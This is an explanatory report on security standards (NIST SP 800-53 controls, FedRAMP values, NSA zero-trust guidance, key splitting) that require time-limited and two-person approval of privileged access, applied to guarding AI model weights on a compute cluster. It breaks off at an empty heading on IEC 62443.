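# Standards and recommendations requiring time-bound and multi-party privileged access

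## Privileged access and the documents that govern it

Privileged access lets its holder change a system, its security settings or other people's permissions, or read the system's most sensitive data. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) catalog of safeguards, lists key management, account management, and database, network and web administration among the privileged roles. Someone must have this access to keep the computers running, but an organization can decide how long each person keeps it and whether one person alone may obtain or use it.

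Some security standards let administrators hold privileged access permanently, some call for a request and a time limit, and some call for a second person's approval. They range from rules that bind US federal agencies to voluntary advice. The choice among them matters to companies that build advanced AI because anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model. Administrators of the machines that store the weights are among the people best placed to copy them.

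### One engineer, two hours

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer needs administrator rights for two hours to reconfigure the storage service on a cluster that holds model weights.

The company could put her in the cluster's administrator group and leave her there. She would then have standing privilege, meaning privileged access that is always available, whether or not she needs it. People often keep such privileges after the need for them has ended. *Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* (2025) attributes this to the difficulty of updating an employee's access automatically as circumstances change. Some standing access is reasonable, though. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on practice at Google, argues against protecting everything to the same degree. In its example scheme, anyone in the company may read public data, but nobody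 has permanent access to read highly sensitive data. Model weights would presumably count as highly sensitive.

Under just-in-time (JIT) access, the engineer has no administrator rights by default. She files a request naming the cluster, the task and the duration. Software checks that she is eligible, grants the rights, and removes them automatically after two hours. Companies usually buy or build privileged access management (PAM) software for this, which stores privileged credentials, brokers their use and records it. The US National Security Agency's (NSA) *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the User Pillar* (2023) recommends JIT policies for highly privileged functions and describes them as highly effective at reducing abuse and containing intruders, but gives no figures. It also warns that PAM tools are an attractive target, because an attacker who controls one also controls the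 systems behind it.

A time limit doesn't restrict what she may do while it runs. Just-enough administration (JEA) limits the grant to the commands and resources that the task needs, so she could restart and reconfigure the storage service but not read the weight files. NSA pairs the two ideas under the name "just in time / just enough access". A company can have one without the other if it grants unlimited rights for two hours, or a permanent right to run one harmless command.

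Multi-party authorization requires two or more parties to approve a grant of access or an action. NIST uses a narrower term, dual authorization, for a rule that an action runs only after two authorized people approve it. Someone who approves two hours of administrator rights has approved whatever the engineer types in that time, whereas someone who approves a restart of one named service knows what they are agreeing to. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues prefer approvals of small, well-defined operations.

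Break-glass access is a prepared way to get privileged access in an emergency when the normal approval path is unavailable or too slow, for example because the approver is asleep or the approval system is down along with the cluster. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google's mechanism bypasses the authorization system completely. Any rule about time limits or approvals needs such an exception, and the exception is itself a powerful form of access.

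### What a time limit removes

A 90-day quarter has 2,160 hours. If the engineer holds administrator rights permanently, they are usable in every one of those hours, nights and holidays included. If she instead gets one two-hour grant a week, thirteen grants cover the quarter and the rights are usable for 26 hours:

26 ÷ 2,160 ≈ 1.2 percent

Someone who steals her password and tries it at a random moment would get administrator rights about one time in 83. But if forty engineers each get a weekly grant at independent times, at least one of them has active administrator rights about 38 percent of the time, and an intruder who can watch all forty accounts needs only one account with those rights.

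The arithmetic also assumes that the thief cannot obtain a grant himself. If the system accepts any request from an eligible account and requires nothing beyond the stolen credential, he can request access and get two hours of it. The rights still expire on schedule, but he can request them at any time during the 2,160 hours. Most of the protection therefore comes from what the system requires before it grants a request. It could require confirmation on a separate device, a second person's approval, or a reference to a real piece of work. Barrett and colleagues describe tying access to a ticket or case number that software can check, so that a made-up number fails. Even then, an intruder already on the engineer's workstation can wait for her next grant, which on this schedule is at most about a week away.

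The 1.2 percent figure measures only the share of hours, not the damage someone can do in them. If the weights occupy one terabyte and the link out of the cluster carries ten gigabits per second (both figures are illustrative), a full copy takes 800 seconds, or just over thirteen minutes, and the two-hour window allows nine copies. An administrator can also use one window to create access that outlasts it. NIST lists creating accounts, managing cryptographic keys and disabling security controls among privileged functions. An intruder who creates a second administrator account in the fifth minute has turned a two-hour grant into standing privilege, unless somebody notices the new account.

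While privileged access is active, it helps to have a narrower grant, a limit on outbound traffic, or monitoring that can end the session early. In Help Net Security's *Where NSA zero trust guidance aligns with enterprise reality* (2026), Brian Soby, chief technology officer of the security company AppOmni, similarly concluded from newer NSA guidance that checks have to continue after login and respond to what the user is doing.

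### Why a second approver is a separate matter

Time limits work best against the theft of credentials that nobody is currently using. NSA cites Verizon's breach report for 2020, in which over 80 percent of breaches due to hacking involved lost or stolen credentials. It also gives two examples. Intruders used compromised credentials to reach personnel records at the US Office of Personnel Management, in a breach disclosed in 2015. In 2021, attackers entered Colonial Pipeline, a fuel pipeline operator, with a compromised password on an old remote-access system. These cases show how intruders get in, but they are weak evidence for JIT access in particular, because the gap NSA identifies in both is multifactor authentication that was missing or came too late.

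A time limit does very little to stop a dishonest engineer who is eligible for access and has a genuine ticket, because she can copy the weights during her two hours. It does equally little when a caller posing as technical support persuades an honest engineer to run a script. Requiring another person to agree first is more useful in both cases, and it also catches mistakes. Barrett and colleagues say that multi-party authorization protects against an insider acting alone and against the compromise of a single workstation, since the second approval has to come from somewhere else.

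Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that multi-party approval can fail. If every approver uses the same centrally managed type of workstation, an attacker who can compromise one can probably compromise several. Google therefore has the requester also confirm risky operations on a hardened phone, though this does not by itself protect against insiders. An engineer may also not feel able to refuse a manager, or a colleague standing over the desk, and Barrett and colleagues consider the system of little value unless people can say no. They suggest letting approvers escalate doubtful cases to a security team afterwards, or having an independent person audit a share of approvals. Waiting for approval also takes up working time, and no approval rule stops two people who have agreed to cheat together.

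Neither control therefore implies the other. A company might require two signatures to add the engineer to the administrator group and then leave her in it for six years. Another might give two hours of full rights to any eligible engineer who clicks a button. Both could truthfully describe their privileged access as controlled. The two controls work well together, and requiring an approver prevents a thief from granting himself access, but a rule that requires expiry should not count as requiring a second person, or the reverse.

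### Kinds of document, and their force

The rules on these matters sit in documents of very different kinds.

| Kind of document | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Control catalog: a numbered list of safeguards to choose from | Nobody, until someone selects a control | Nobody, until then |
| Baseline: the controls selected as a starting point for a class of systems | US federal agencies, in the case of NIST's security baselines; volunteers elsewhere | The agency's own officials and assessors, and inspectors general |
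| Overlay: a published modification of a baseline for one kind of system or threat | Whoever adopts it or has to adopt it | Usually whoever checks the baseline |
| Maturity model: successive stages of practice | Nobody by itself; a separate order may require progress | Often the organization itself |
| Certifiable standard: requirements written for outside audit | Organizations that seek the certificate or report, often because a customer or contract demands it | An outside auditor |
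| Research recommendation | Nobody | Nobody |
| Company commitment | The company that made it, as far as its wording goes | The company, unless it lets an outsider in |

NIST's catalog describes dual authorization in AC-3(2), a control enhancement (a numbered addition to a base control), but its inclusion there doesn't require anyone to use it. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) explains how organizations select controls. An organization rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, takes the highest of the three ratings as the system's impact level, and starts from the baseline for low, moderate or high impact. A cluster holding valuable weights would count as high-impact on confidentiality alone, even if a day's outage would do little harm. Some enhancements belong to no baseline, and an organization adds those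 only if it sees a need.

Many controls also contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. AC-6(7), for example, calls for a review of users' privileges at a frequency the organization chooses, which could be monthly or every five years. The organization may then tailor the baseline by removing, adding or adjusting controls. It has to record its reasons, and responsible officials approve the resulting plan.

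The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and a White House budget office circular require a minimum set of controls for federal information and federal systems, including systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf. National security systems follow separate instructions. A private AI developer's own cluster would ordinarily fall outside these requirements, but the developer may use the baselines voluntarily.

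A developer that does so should check the baselines' assumptions. NIST states that the baselines do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who pursue a target for a long time), and that an organization facing either will likely need additional controls. Anyone guarding valuable model weights has to assume both. A claim to meet even the high baseline is therefore weaker evidence that the engineer's two hours of access are properly controlled than it appears to be. NIST's remedy for a whole class of systems is an overlay, which can add controls and set agreed values where the controls leave them blank. NIST lists insider threats as a possible subject for an overlay.

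Maturity models work differently, because an organization can be at any stage without breaking a rule. The 2023 NSA guidance describes stages of maturity for zero trust, an approach in which being on the company network does not by itself give a user access. In the preparation phase, administrators manage groups by hand. At basic maturity, the organization runs PAM for everyone with highly privileged functions. JIT and JEA are added at the intermediate stage, and at the advanced stage access decisions also draw on indicators of risk about the user and the device. The engineer with permanent rights could therefore work at an organization that correctly reports basic maturity. NSA writes mainly for owners and operators of national security systems and strongly recommends that they move to higher stages. The duty to plan for zero trust comes from presidential directives. The Defense Department's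 framework is more granular. According to NSA's *User Pillar*, it begins with an inventory of regular and privileged users, which an organization needs in order to determine whose rights should expire.

Certification to standards such as ISO 27001 involves an outside auditor, but the audit covers a defined scope, so a certificate for a company's sales systems is no evidence about its training cluster. The best-known research recommendation for model weights comes from the research organization RAND. It is a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the class of attacker it should withstand. Company commitments appear mostly in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that a developer writes, and can usually revise, stating which safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable.

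### Four questions

Documents this unlike each other can still be compared by asking the same things of every clause:

1. Does the privilege expire?
2. Who must approve it?
3. Is the clause mandatory?
4. Who verifies it?

A periodic review is easy to mistake for a time limit, but under a review an engineer keeps her privileged access until someone decides to remove it, whereas a time limit ends that access unless someone decides to renew it. When a standard requires a second person's approval, it matters whether that person approves the account, a two-hour grant of access or the individual command, and whether they are free to refuse.

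A description of a requirement as mandatory should specify who must comply and, where the clause leaves a value blank, what that value is. A rule that access rights must end after a period the company chooses is formally mandatory but may constrain very little. Verification can mean that an assessor read the policy, or that she tested whether the software follows it. To test this for an engineer's two hours of privileged access, she would need the request, the approver's name, the time the system removed the rights, and a list of any accounts the engineer created in between.

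## Temporary accounts and temporary privileges in NIST SP 800-53

A company can give the engineer two hours of administrator rights by opening a second account for the job and deleting it two hours later, or by adding the rights to her permanent account and then removing them. The effect on her work is much the same, but the moderate and high baselines in SP 800-53 require temporary accounts to expire, while no baseline requires this of privileges on a permanent account. An organization can still use several controls in the catalog to write such a rule.

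The relevant controls are AC-2 (account management), AC-6 (least privilege, the principle that users get only the access their tasks need), and their enhancements.

### Accounts that expire

AC-2(2) requires organizations to automatically remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts after a set period. NIST explains that the timer keeps removal from depending on an administrator's convenience. Organizations open temporary accounts through their normal procedures for short-term needs. A contractor who spends two weeks installing storage might get one, and without a timer the account could outlast the contract.

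AC-2(2) is mostly a housekeeping rule. A temporary account may have no privileges, and AC-2(2) does not require privileged accounts to be temporary. NIST lists temporary accounts, along with shared, anonymous and guest accounts, among the types an organization may want to prohibit because of the risk. If a company bans them and gives every administrator a permanent account, AC-2(2) will apply to few or no accounts.

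A company can still build just-in-time access on this control by creating a new administrator account for each approved job and setting the period to two hours. The choice between removing and disabling the account matters because a disabled account typically keeps its group memberships, so anyone able to re-enable it can restore its rights in one step. Expiry also does not affect any other account the engineer created during the two hours. AC-2(4), which is also in the moderate and high baselines, requires an automatic record whenever someone creates or enables an account, but someone still has to review those records.

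AC-2(3) requires an organization to disable accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone, violate policy or have been inactive for a period it chooses. This would apply to a forgotten administrator account, but not to the account of an engineer who logs in every week.

### Privileges that expire on a lasting account

AC-2(6), dynamic privilege management, comes closest to just-in-time access. NIST contrasts dynamic privilege management with static accounts and predefined privileges, observing that people's identities stay fairly constant while their privileges change more often with the organization's needs. Its examples include adjusting privileges automatically when someone works outside their normal hours, when their job changes, or when a system is under duress. A two-hour grant would fit among these examples, but NIST doesn't mention one. The control only requires an organization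 to implement the dynamic capabilities it has defined, so a company that adopts AC-2(6) still has to write its own rule about expiry.

NIST also gives the example of revoking privileges immediately, without requiring the user to end the session and start a new one. This matters because many systems check a user's group memberships only at login. If the company removes the engineer from the administrator group at four o'clock, her open session may keep its full rights until she logs out, so a two-hour grant can last all night.

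Session limits do not make a user's privileges temporary. AC-12, in the moderate and high baselines, requires a system to end user sessions automatically on conditions that the organization chooses, such as a period of inactivity or a time of day, but someone with permanent rights can log in again. NIST also notes that ending a session does not stop processes that the user specifically created to continue afterwards, so a job copying the weight files could keep running.

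AC-2(7) is the one enhancement devoted to privileged user accounts. It requires an organization to:

- assign privileges through roles (a "storage administrator" role, say, with a fixed bundle of rights) or through rules about attributes of the user;
- monitor those assignments and any changes to the roles or attributes;
- revoke access when an assignment is no longer appropriate.

AC-2(7) has no time limit and doesn't call for automatic removal. An organization could decide that the engineer's assignment stops being appropriate when she finishes reconfiguring the storage service, or that it remains appropriate for as long as she stays on the team.

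AC-2(8), dynamic account management, covers accounts that a system creates at runtime for people or programs it did not previously know. For example, a system could use such accounts to admit a partner organization's staff under an agreed trust relationship. A company that generates a one-off account for each administrative job might cite AC-2(8) as well as AC-2(2), but AC-2(8) does not limit how long the account lasts.

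The high baseline does contain one control that can put a time limit on a privilege. AC-2(11) requires the system to enforce usage conditions on chosen accounts, and NIST's examples are certain days of the week, times of day and specific durations. Under this wording, the company could restrict administrator accounts to an approved window of at most two hours. It could also allow them on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., which leaves them usable for 50 of the 168 hours in a week, or about 30 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for one two-hour grant a week. Or it could require a company-managed laptop and set no time limit.

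### Least privilege and periodic review

Under AC-6, organizations are to allow only the authorized access that users, or processes acting for them, need for their assigned tasks. Most of its ten enhancements concern who may hold privileges and what they may do with them.

AC-6(1) and AC-6(5) require the engineer's company to name the people or roles allowed to reach security functions and to hold privileged accounts. AC-6(2) requires her to use a separate, ordinary account or role for work such as email. AC-6(3) allows chosen privileged commands over a network only for a compelling operational need, and the company must record the reason in its security plan. AC-6(9) requires the company to log the privileged functions she runs, and AC-6(10) requires it to prevent ordinary users from running them.

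The remaining restrictions are more specialized. AC-6(4) calls for separate processing domains, so that a user can have extensive rights inside a virtual machine but few on the physical computer that runs it. AC-6(6) bans privileged access by outsiders, although NIST lets organizations count contractors and guest researchers as insiders. AC-6(8) prevents software the organization specifies from running with higher privileges than the person using it.

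These controls are closer to just-enough administration than to just-in-time access, because they limit what the engineer may do regardless of how long she holds the right.

AC-6(7) adds a time element to the family by requiring periodic review of users' privileges. If the company reviews them once a year and the engineer's need ends at a random point between reviews, her rights will outlast the need by six months on average and by almost a year at worst, unless something else prompts their removal. A grant that expires after two hours can outlast the need by two hours at most.

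Other controls may prompt removal sooner. AC-2 requires the organization to notify account managers, within a period it chooses, when someone leaves or transfers, or when their use of the system or need to know changes. But those are changes in a person's job. If the engineer's job stays the same and she needs administrator rights for two hours every week, a reviewer will correctly find that she still needs them, and she will keep them around the clock until the next review.

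### Which baselines select the controls

The table compares the selections in NIST's baselines with those in *Access Control (AC)*, a 2026 reference page from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets cloud services for US government agencies. FedRAMP's Classes B, C and D appear to correspond to NIST's low, moderate and high baselines.

| Control | Subject | NIST baselines | FedRAMP classes | Can it end a privilege after a set time? |
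|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2(2) | Automatic removal or disabling of temporary and emergency accounts | Moderate, high | C, D | Only by ending the whole account |
| AC-2(6) | Dynamic privilege management | None | None | Yes, if the organization defines it that way |
| AC-2(7) | Privileged user accounts | None | C, D | No set time; revocation when no longer appropriate |
| AC-2(8) | Dynamic account management | None | None | No set time |
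| AC-2(11) | Usage conditions | High | D | Yes, if the organization chooses such a condition |
| AC-6 | Least privilege | Moderate, high | C, D | No set time |
| AC-6(1), (2), (5), (9), (10) | Who may use privileged functions, separate accounts, logging | Moderate, high | C, D | No |
| AC-6(3) | Privileged commands over a network | High | D | No |
| AC-6(4), (6) | Separate processing domains; ban on outsiders | None | None | No |
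| AC-6(7) | Periodic review of privileges | Moderate, high | C, D | No; privileges last until a reviewer removes them |
| AC-6(8) | Privilege levels of software | None | D | No |

The low baseline includes neither AC-2(2) nor any part of AC-6, so a system rated low-impact can meet it without a general least-privilege rule. This shouldn't matter for a cluster that holds valuable weights, provided the developer rates its impact honestly.

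FedRAMP selects AC-2(7) for Classes C and D, which goes further than NIST's high baseline. Cloud providers in those classes must monitor privileged assignments and revoke them when they are no longer appropriate, but the control sets no time limit on the assignments.

These selections are current. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), last updated on July 24, 2026, lists release 5.2.0 of August 27, 2025 as the newest version of the catalog. NIST prepared that release in response to an executive order on cybersecurity, adding guidance on deploying patches and updates securely. The release added SA-15(13), SA-24 and SI-2(7) and revised SI-7(12), all outside the access control family. The list of changes does not include AC-2, AC-6 or their enhancements. NIST (2025) also reissued the baselines for consistency, without altering them.

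### Who fills in the time limits

AC-2(2) lets the organization choose whether to remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts. The period before this happens is an organization-defined parameter, which can differ between the two account types. NIST sets no default or maximum, so an agency can choose two hours, 30 days or a year.

NIST's tailoring guidance notes that laws, directives, policies or industry practice may dictate the time period. Once the organization has chosen a period, it becomes a permanent part of the control and goes into the system's security plan. The responsible official could refuse to sign a plan with a one-year period. If the official does sign, an assessor has to test the system against that period, and software that reliably disables temporary accounts on day 365 would pass.

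Even where a control uses the word "automatically", NIST allows organizations to substitute manual procedures as a compensating control if automation is unavailable, too costly or technically infeasible. They must explain why and accept the remaining risk. NIST also expects tailoring decisions to be defensible, and the White House budget office can forbid agencies from tailoring particular controls.

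Agencies often set values centrally so that each system's owner does not have to. The Department of Education (2025), for example, attaches a summary of its parameters to its access control standard. Authorities that oversee many organizations can do the same, and several have filled in AC-2(2):

- For FedRAMP's high baseline, Microsoft's *Configure identity access controls to meet FedRAMP High Impact level* gives the value as disabling the account 24 hours after its last use.
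- For FedRAMP's moderate baseline, Cloudaware's *AC-2(2) Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management (M)(H)* gives no more than 96 hours after last use.
- The FBI's rules for criminal justice information require removal within 72 hours, in the copy at myctrl.tools' *AC-2(2)—Account Management (2)*.
- A Defense Department configuration guide for AIX, an IBM operating system, requires removal or disabling after 72 hours or sooner, according to Tenable's *CCI 000016*.

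The effect of a time limit depends on when the clock starts. Suppose the company opens a temporary administrator account on Monday morning for the engineer's two-hour job. If the 72 hours run from the account's creation, which seems the natural reading, the account ends on Thursday morning however often it is used, after 36 times as long as she needed. FedRAMP's former limits of 24 and 96 hours ran from last use, so they limited inactivity rather than the account's total life. Under the 24-hour limit, if she logs out after two hours and nobody logs in again, the account ends on Tuesday, 26 hours after it opened. But if anyone logs in once a day, whether the engineer or a thief with her password, the 24 hours start again each time and the account need never expire. Under the 96-hour limit, a login every three days would keep it open.

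FedRAMP also seems to be phasing out both values. The 2026 reference page assigns no value to AC-2(2), AC-2(11) or AC-6(7), so the cloud provider sets the period for temporary accounts, the usage conditions and the frequency of reviews. Within the access control family, FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* still assigns values only to AC-6(1), AC-6(2) and AC-6(8). Those values specify which functions, information and software the controls cover, and none of them sets a length of time.

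The same guidance requires phishing-resistant multifactor authentication for privileged accounts, which makes a stolen password far less useful, but it does not specify how long those accounts should keep their privileges.

Some providers may still be using the older periods. FedRAMP has announced that its consolidated rules for 2026 will be valid until December 31, 2028, and has promised a transition plan that lets providers adopt new guidance as part of their annual assessments. It listed reducing the burden on providers as one aim of the revision, though in a proposal that covers other control families. A contract or audit report that cites "the FedRAMP value" for AC-2(2) should therefore specify the version.

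### A permanent administrator under the high baseline

Suppose the AI developer adopts the high baseline voluntarily and wants to keep its engineer in the administrator group permanently. It could complete the relevant controls like this:

- **AC-2:** the head of infrastructure approves each new administrator account, once, when someone requests it.
- **AC-2(2):** the system deletes temporary accounts after 30 days. The engineer's account is not temporary.
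- **AC-2(11):** administrators may connect only from company-managed workstations.
- **AC-6(3):** remote maintenance of the cluster is the compelling need for privileged commands over the network.
- **AC-6(5):** only members of the cluster administration team may hold privileged accounts.
- **AC-6(7):** the head of infrastructure reviews the team's privileges once a year.
- **AC-12:** sessions end after fifteen minutes of inactivity.

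The engineer could hold her rights for six years on these terms, with a signed review each year, and no clause would require them to expire. The baseline would still give the company logs of her privileged actions, and AC-2(12), also in the high baseline, would require monitoring for atypical use, such as a login at three in the morning. Under AC-5, which covers separation of duties, NIST also expects different people to administer access and audit functions. These protections help the company notice misuse, but they don't shorten the time during which misuse is possible.

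A serious objection to this reading comes from AC-6 itself, which permits only access that is necessary for assigned tasks. The engineer's task takes two hours a week. She does not need administrator rights for the other 166 hours, so standing privilege seems to violate the base control however often somebody reviews it.

The wording of AC-6 allows that interpretation, but NIST's discussion gives it little support. NIST writes about specific duties and systems, privilege levels no higher than necessary, and creating additional roles and accounts to achieve least privilege. These all concern the breadth of access, and the discussion doesn't mention duration. An "assigned organizational task" can also be a continuing responsibility, such as keeping the storage service running, as well as a single change to it.

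AC-6(7) also suggests that AC-6 allows static privileges. It notes that the need for privileges may change as missions, technologies or threats change, and calls for a periodic review to confirm that the original reasons still hold. This implies that privileges normally continue from one review to the next. In AC-2(6), NIST describes dynamic privileges as an alternative to static ones but leaves them out of every baseline, which would be odd if AC-6 already ruled out static privileges.

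Neither inference is conclusive. Periodic reviews are compatible with expiring privileges, because a company with just-in-time access still has to review who is eligible to request it. A control's absence from the baselines also doesn't mean NIST approves of the alternative, since NIST warns that organizations facing insider threats or advanced persistent threats will likely need more than the baselines contain. On balance, though, a permanent administrator account with periodic review can satisfy the high baseline as written. An assessor would have better grounds to object if the engineer needed her rights for only two hours a year, and better still if those rights let her read weight files that she never needs for her work, because the discussion of AC-6 directly addresses such excess.

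The developer could close the gap using only controls in the catalog. For AC-2(11), it could specify that administrator accounts work only within an approved window of at most two hours. It could also add AC-2(6) and define the capability as automatic removal of administrator rights when that window ends, including from sessions already open. An assessor would then have a definite limit to test. An overlay could also set these values, and the Defense Department has published overlays for zero trust. Anyone judging a developer's claim to meet the high baseline will learn more from the values it chose for AC-2(11) and AC-6(7) than from the claim itself.

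To require a second person's approval before a privileged command runs, the developer would also have to add AC-3(2), dual authorization, which is not in any of NIST's baselines either.

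## Dual authorization in NIST SP 800-53 and industrial security standards

AC-3(2) requires an organization to enforce dual authorization, the approval of two authorized individuals, for the privileged commands or other actions it lists. NIST says the aim is to reduce the risk from insiders.

To enforce dual authorization, software has to block the action until both people have approved it. If an AI developer only tells an engineer to ask a colleague before copying weight files, she can still copy them without asking. A colleague who reads the log the next morning would discover the copy too late to prevent it.

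The wording does not specify whether the engineer who types the command counts as one of the two people. A related control on system changes, CM-5(4), has two people "approve and implement" each change. This suggests that the engineer does count and would need only one colleague's approval. If a scheduled job starts the action, nobody has approved it yet, so two people would have to.

### Filling in the blank

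NIST sets no minimum list of actions. The developer could list one harmless command and satisfy AC-3(2).

An effective list of actions requiring dual authorization is hard to write because an administrator can usually reach a file's contents in several ways. She can copy the file, take a snapshot of the storage volume, attach the disk to another machine, or read the memory of a program that has loaded the file. A rule that covers only the copy command leaves the other routes open. It is safer to define the action by its effect, as anything that gives a person readable weights outside the approved machines. The list should also include changes to the approval software. Otherwise, the administrator could switch the check off, copy the files, and switch it back on without anyone else's approval.

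Because AC-3(2) covers "other organization-defined actions", the developer could also satisfy it by listing only the activation of administrator rights. Nobody would then have to approve the commands the engineer runs afterwards, so an assessor needs to see the list before giving the developer credit for dual authorization.

### Collusion and urgent action

Any two-person rule assumes that two people are much less likely to conspire than one person is to misbehave alone, a principle that the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* states directly. How much less likely depends partly on who picks the approver. Imagine that one colleague in 200 would help steal the weights, and that the engineer may send her request to any of twenty colleagues. The chance that at least one of them would help is

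1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent

If the system picks the approver at random, the chance that a given request reaches a willing accomplice is 0.5 percent. (The one in 200 is invented, and an engineer who sounds out twenty colleagues would probably be reported by one of them.)

NIST suggests that organizations consider rotating dual authorization duties to reduce the risk of collusion. A fixed rota helps less than choosing the approver at random, because an engineer can wait for her accomplice's turn. Even with random selection, she could keep submitting and cancelling requests until her accomplice was chosen, so someone should also review cancelled requests.

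NIST also tells organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization when an immediate response is necessary to ensure public and environmental safety. Under an older wording, which Tenable reproduces, organizations do not require dual authorization in those situations. A security requirements guide on STIG Viewer (2013) likewise advised against using it there, because getting a second approval takes time. The current text lets an organization require dual authorization even in emergencies, if it has weighed the risk. The caution is limited to public and environmental safety, so it would cover a chemical release, but it doesn't obviously cover a cluster outage that only costs the developer money.

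### The four narrower enhancements

Four other enhancements apply dual authorization to particular kinds of action. NIST includes neither these four nor AC-3(2) in any baseline.

| Control | What needs two people | Example on the engineer's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Privileged commands or other actions on the organization's list | Copying weight files to an outside machine |
| AU-9(5) | Moving or deleting chosen audit information | Deleting the log of who read the weights |
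| CM-5(4) | Changing chosen system components or system-level information | Changing the firewall rules around the cluster |
| CP-9(7) | Deleting or destroying backups | Erasing the last spare copy of a model |
| MP-6(7) | Sanitizing storage media | Wiping a retired drive |

Only AC-3(2) can directly cover the theft of weights by copying. CP-9(7) guards against sabotage but does not stop anyone from copying the weights from a backup. MP-6(7) has some bearing on secrecy, since a badly wiped drive can leave the building with readable weights on it, but it does not stop someone from removing an unwiped drive.

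Under AU-9(5), the organization chooses whether dual authorization covers moving audit information, deleting it or both, and the choice may vary by type of audit information, according to Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, which uses an older phrasing. The engineer could not erase the record of a copy by herself, but she might still turn logging off beforehand, since that doesn't move or delete any audit information. To prevent that, the developer would have to list the logging settings under CM-5(4) or AC-3(2).

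CM-5(4) is stricter than AC-3(2) about who the two people can be. As reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, it requires both to have the skill to judge whether a proposed change correctly implements an approved one, and it holds both accountable for the change. AC-3(2) requires only that they be authorized, so a finance director with approval rights could be the second person without understanding what the command does.

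Dual authorization also appears in NIST's SP 800-172, which contains enhanced requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information (sensitive government information that is not classified). Requirement 3.1.1e, as given in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*, calls for dual authorization of critical or sensitive operations affecting such information. An AI developer would normally be subject to that requirement only through government work. For national security systems, the interagency Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) provides the guidance on selecting controls in *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022).

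### Other arrangements that involve a second person

Companies have several ways of involving more than one person in sensitive work. Any of them can easily be called two-person control, but they protect the weights to very different degrees.

**Separation of duties.** AC-5, which is in the moderate and high baselines, requires an organization to identify duties that different people should hold and to set access rights accordingly. The developer might let the engineer administer storage while another team holds the decryption keys. She could then copy the encrypted files but not read them. However, she could still delete every weight file on the cluster without anyone's agreement, whereas dual authorization would require a second person to approve the deletion. Separating these duties also wouldn't stop her from reading the weights if her access rights let her reach the machines where they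 are decrypted.

**Manager approval of an access request.** Under AC-2, the engineer's manager might approve her account only once, on her first day. That would stop a stranger from getting an account through the normal process, but neither the engineer nor a thief using her account would need the manager's approval again.

If the engineer changes the storage service by editing a configuration file, code review is a good way to meet CM-5(4) because a colleague can read the exact change before it takes effect. This works only if the system refuses unreviewed changes and cancels an approval when the author edits the file afterwards. Code review does not cover commands that she types directly into a running machine. A reviewer may also miss a harmful line in a long change, or approve the change without reading it.

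**Splitting a key.** The developer can divide the key that decrypts the weights among *n* people so that any *m* of them must cooperate to use it. In the scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the curve. For two of three holders, the curve is a straight line. If the key is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the holders get the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3:

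7 + 3 × 1 = 10, 7 + 3 × 2 = 13, 7 + 3 × 3 = 16

Any two holders can draw the line and read off the 7, but a single holder cannot, because lines through one point can cross the axis anywhere. For larger *m*, the curve is a polynomial of degree *m* − 1. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime so that fewer than *m* shares reveal nothing about the key.

Key splitting does not depend on approval software, so an administrator who controls that software still cannot reconstruct the key from her own share. But it protects the key only until the holders combine their shares. The whole key then exists on some machine, and anyone who copies it from there no longer needs the holders. Some systems avoid this by having each holder compute part of the decryption separately. Even then, a cluster that runs the model normally has the decrypted weights in memory, where an administrator of the machine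 may be able to read them. The developer would still need a rule for what the engineer can do after the holders have unlocked the weights.

Splitting also makes it easy to calculate how often absences will block access. If each holder is reachable 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, a rule requiring both of two holders can be met 81 percent of the time, and one requiring any three of five can be met about 99.1 percent of the time.

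### Can software be the second party?

A policy engine, a program that checks each request against written rules, might allow an engineer to copy a weight file after confirming that she has an open ticket, a company laptop and an approved destination. The developer might call this dual authorization, with the engineer as one party and the engine as the other.

The NIST wording does not support counting software as one of the two approvers in dual authorization. AC-3(2) requires two authorized *individuals*, whereas NIST writes "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" in AC-6 when it means to include software. CM-5(4) also suggests human approvers, because a program cannot be accountable for a change the way an employee can. myctrl.tools' *IAC-20.5 Dual Authorization for Privileged Commands*, a control from another framework, calls for automated mechanisms to enforce dual authorization,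 but this does not make the software an approver.

The base control, AC-3, already requires a system to enforce approved authorizations according to the organization's policies, which is what a policy engine does. If the engine's decision counted as the second approval, almost every permission check on an ordinary computer would be dual authorization, and AC-3(2) would add nothing to AC-3.

The requirement in AC-3(2) never defines dual authorization, and the word "individuals" appears only in NIST's explanatory discussion, so one could argue that the engine qualifies as an approver. The engine may also be a better checker than a person, because it applies the same test at any hour and a manager can't pressure it. These are good reasons to run one alongside the human approver. However, if the engineer can change the engine's rules, she controls both approvals. Requiring two other people to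 agree to every rule change comes closer to the purpose of AC-3(2), but they would be approving a class of actions in advance, without seeing the specific action.

The same reasoning excludes an AI model that reads each command and judges whether it looks safe. The model might well have the skill that CM-5(4) requires of a reviewer, but it would not be an authorized individual. The Defense Department's use of automated approvals for privileged access does not change the meaning of AC-3(2). No baseline includes AC-3(2), so a developer that prefers an automated check can decline the control and describe its check accurately.

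### Dual approval in IEC 62443

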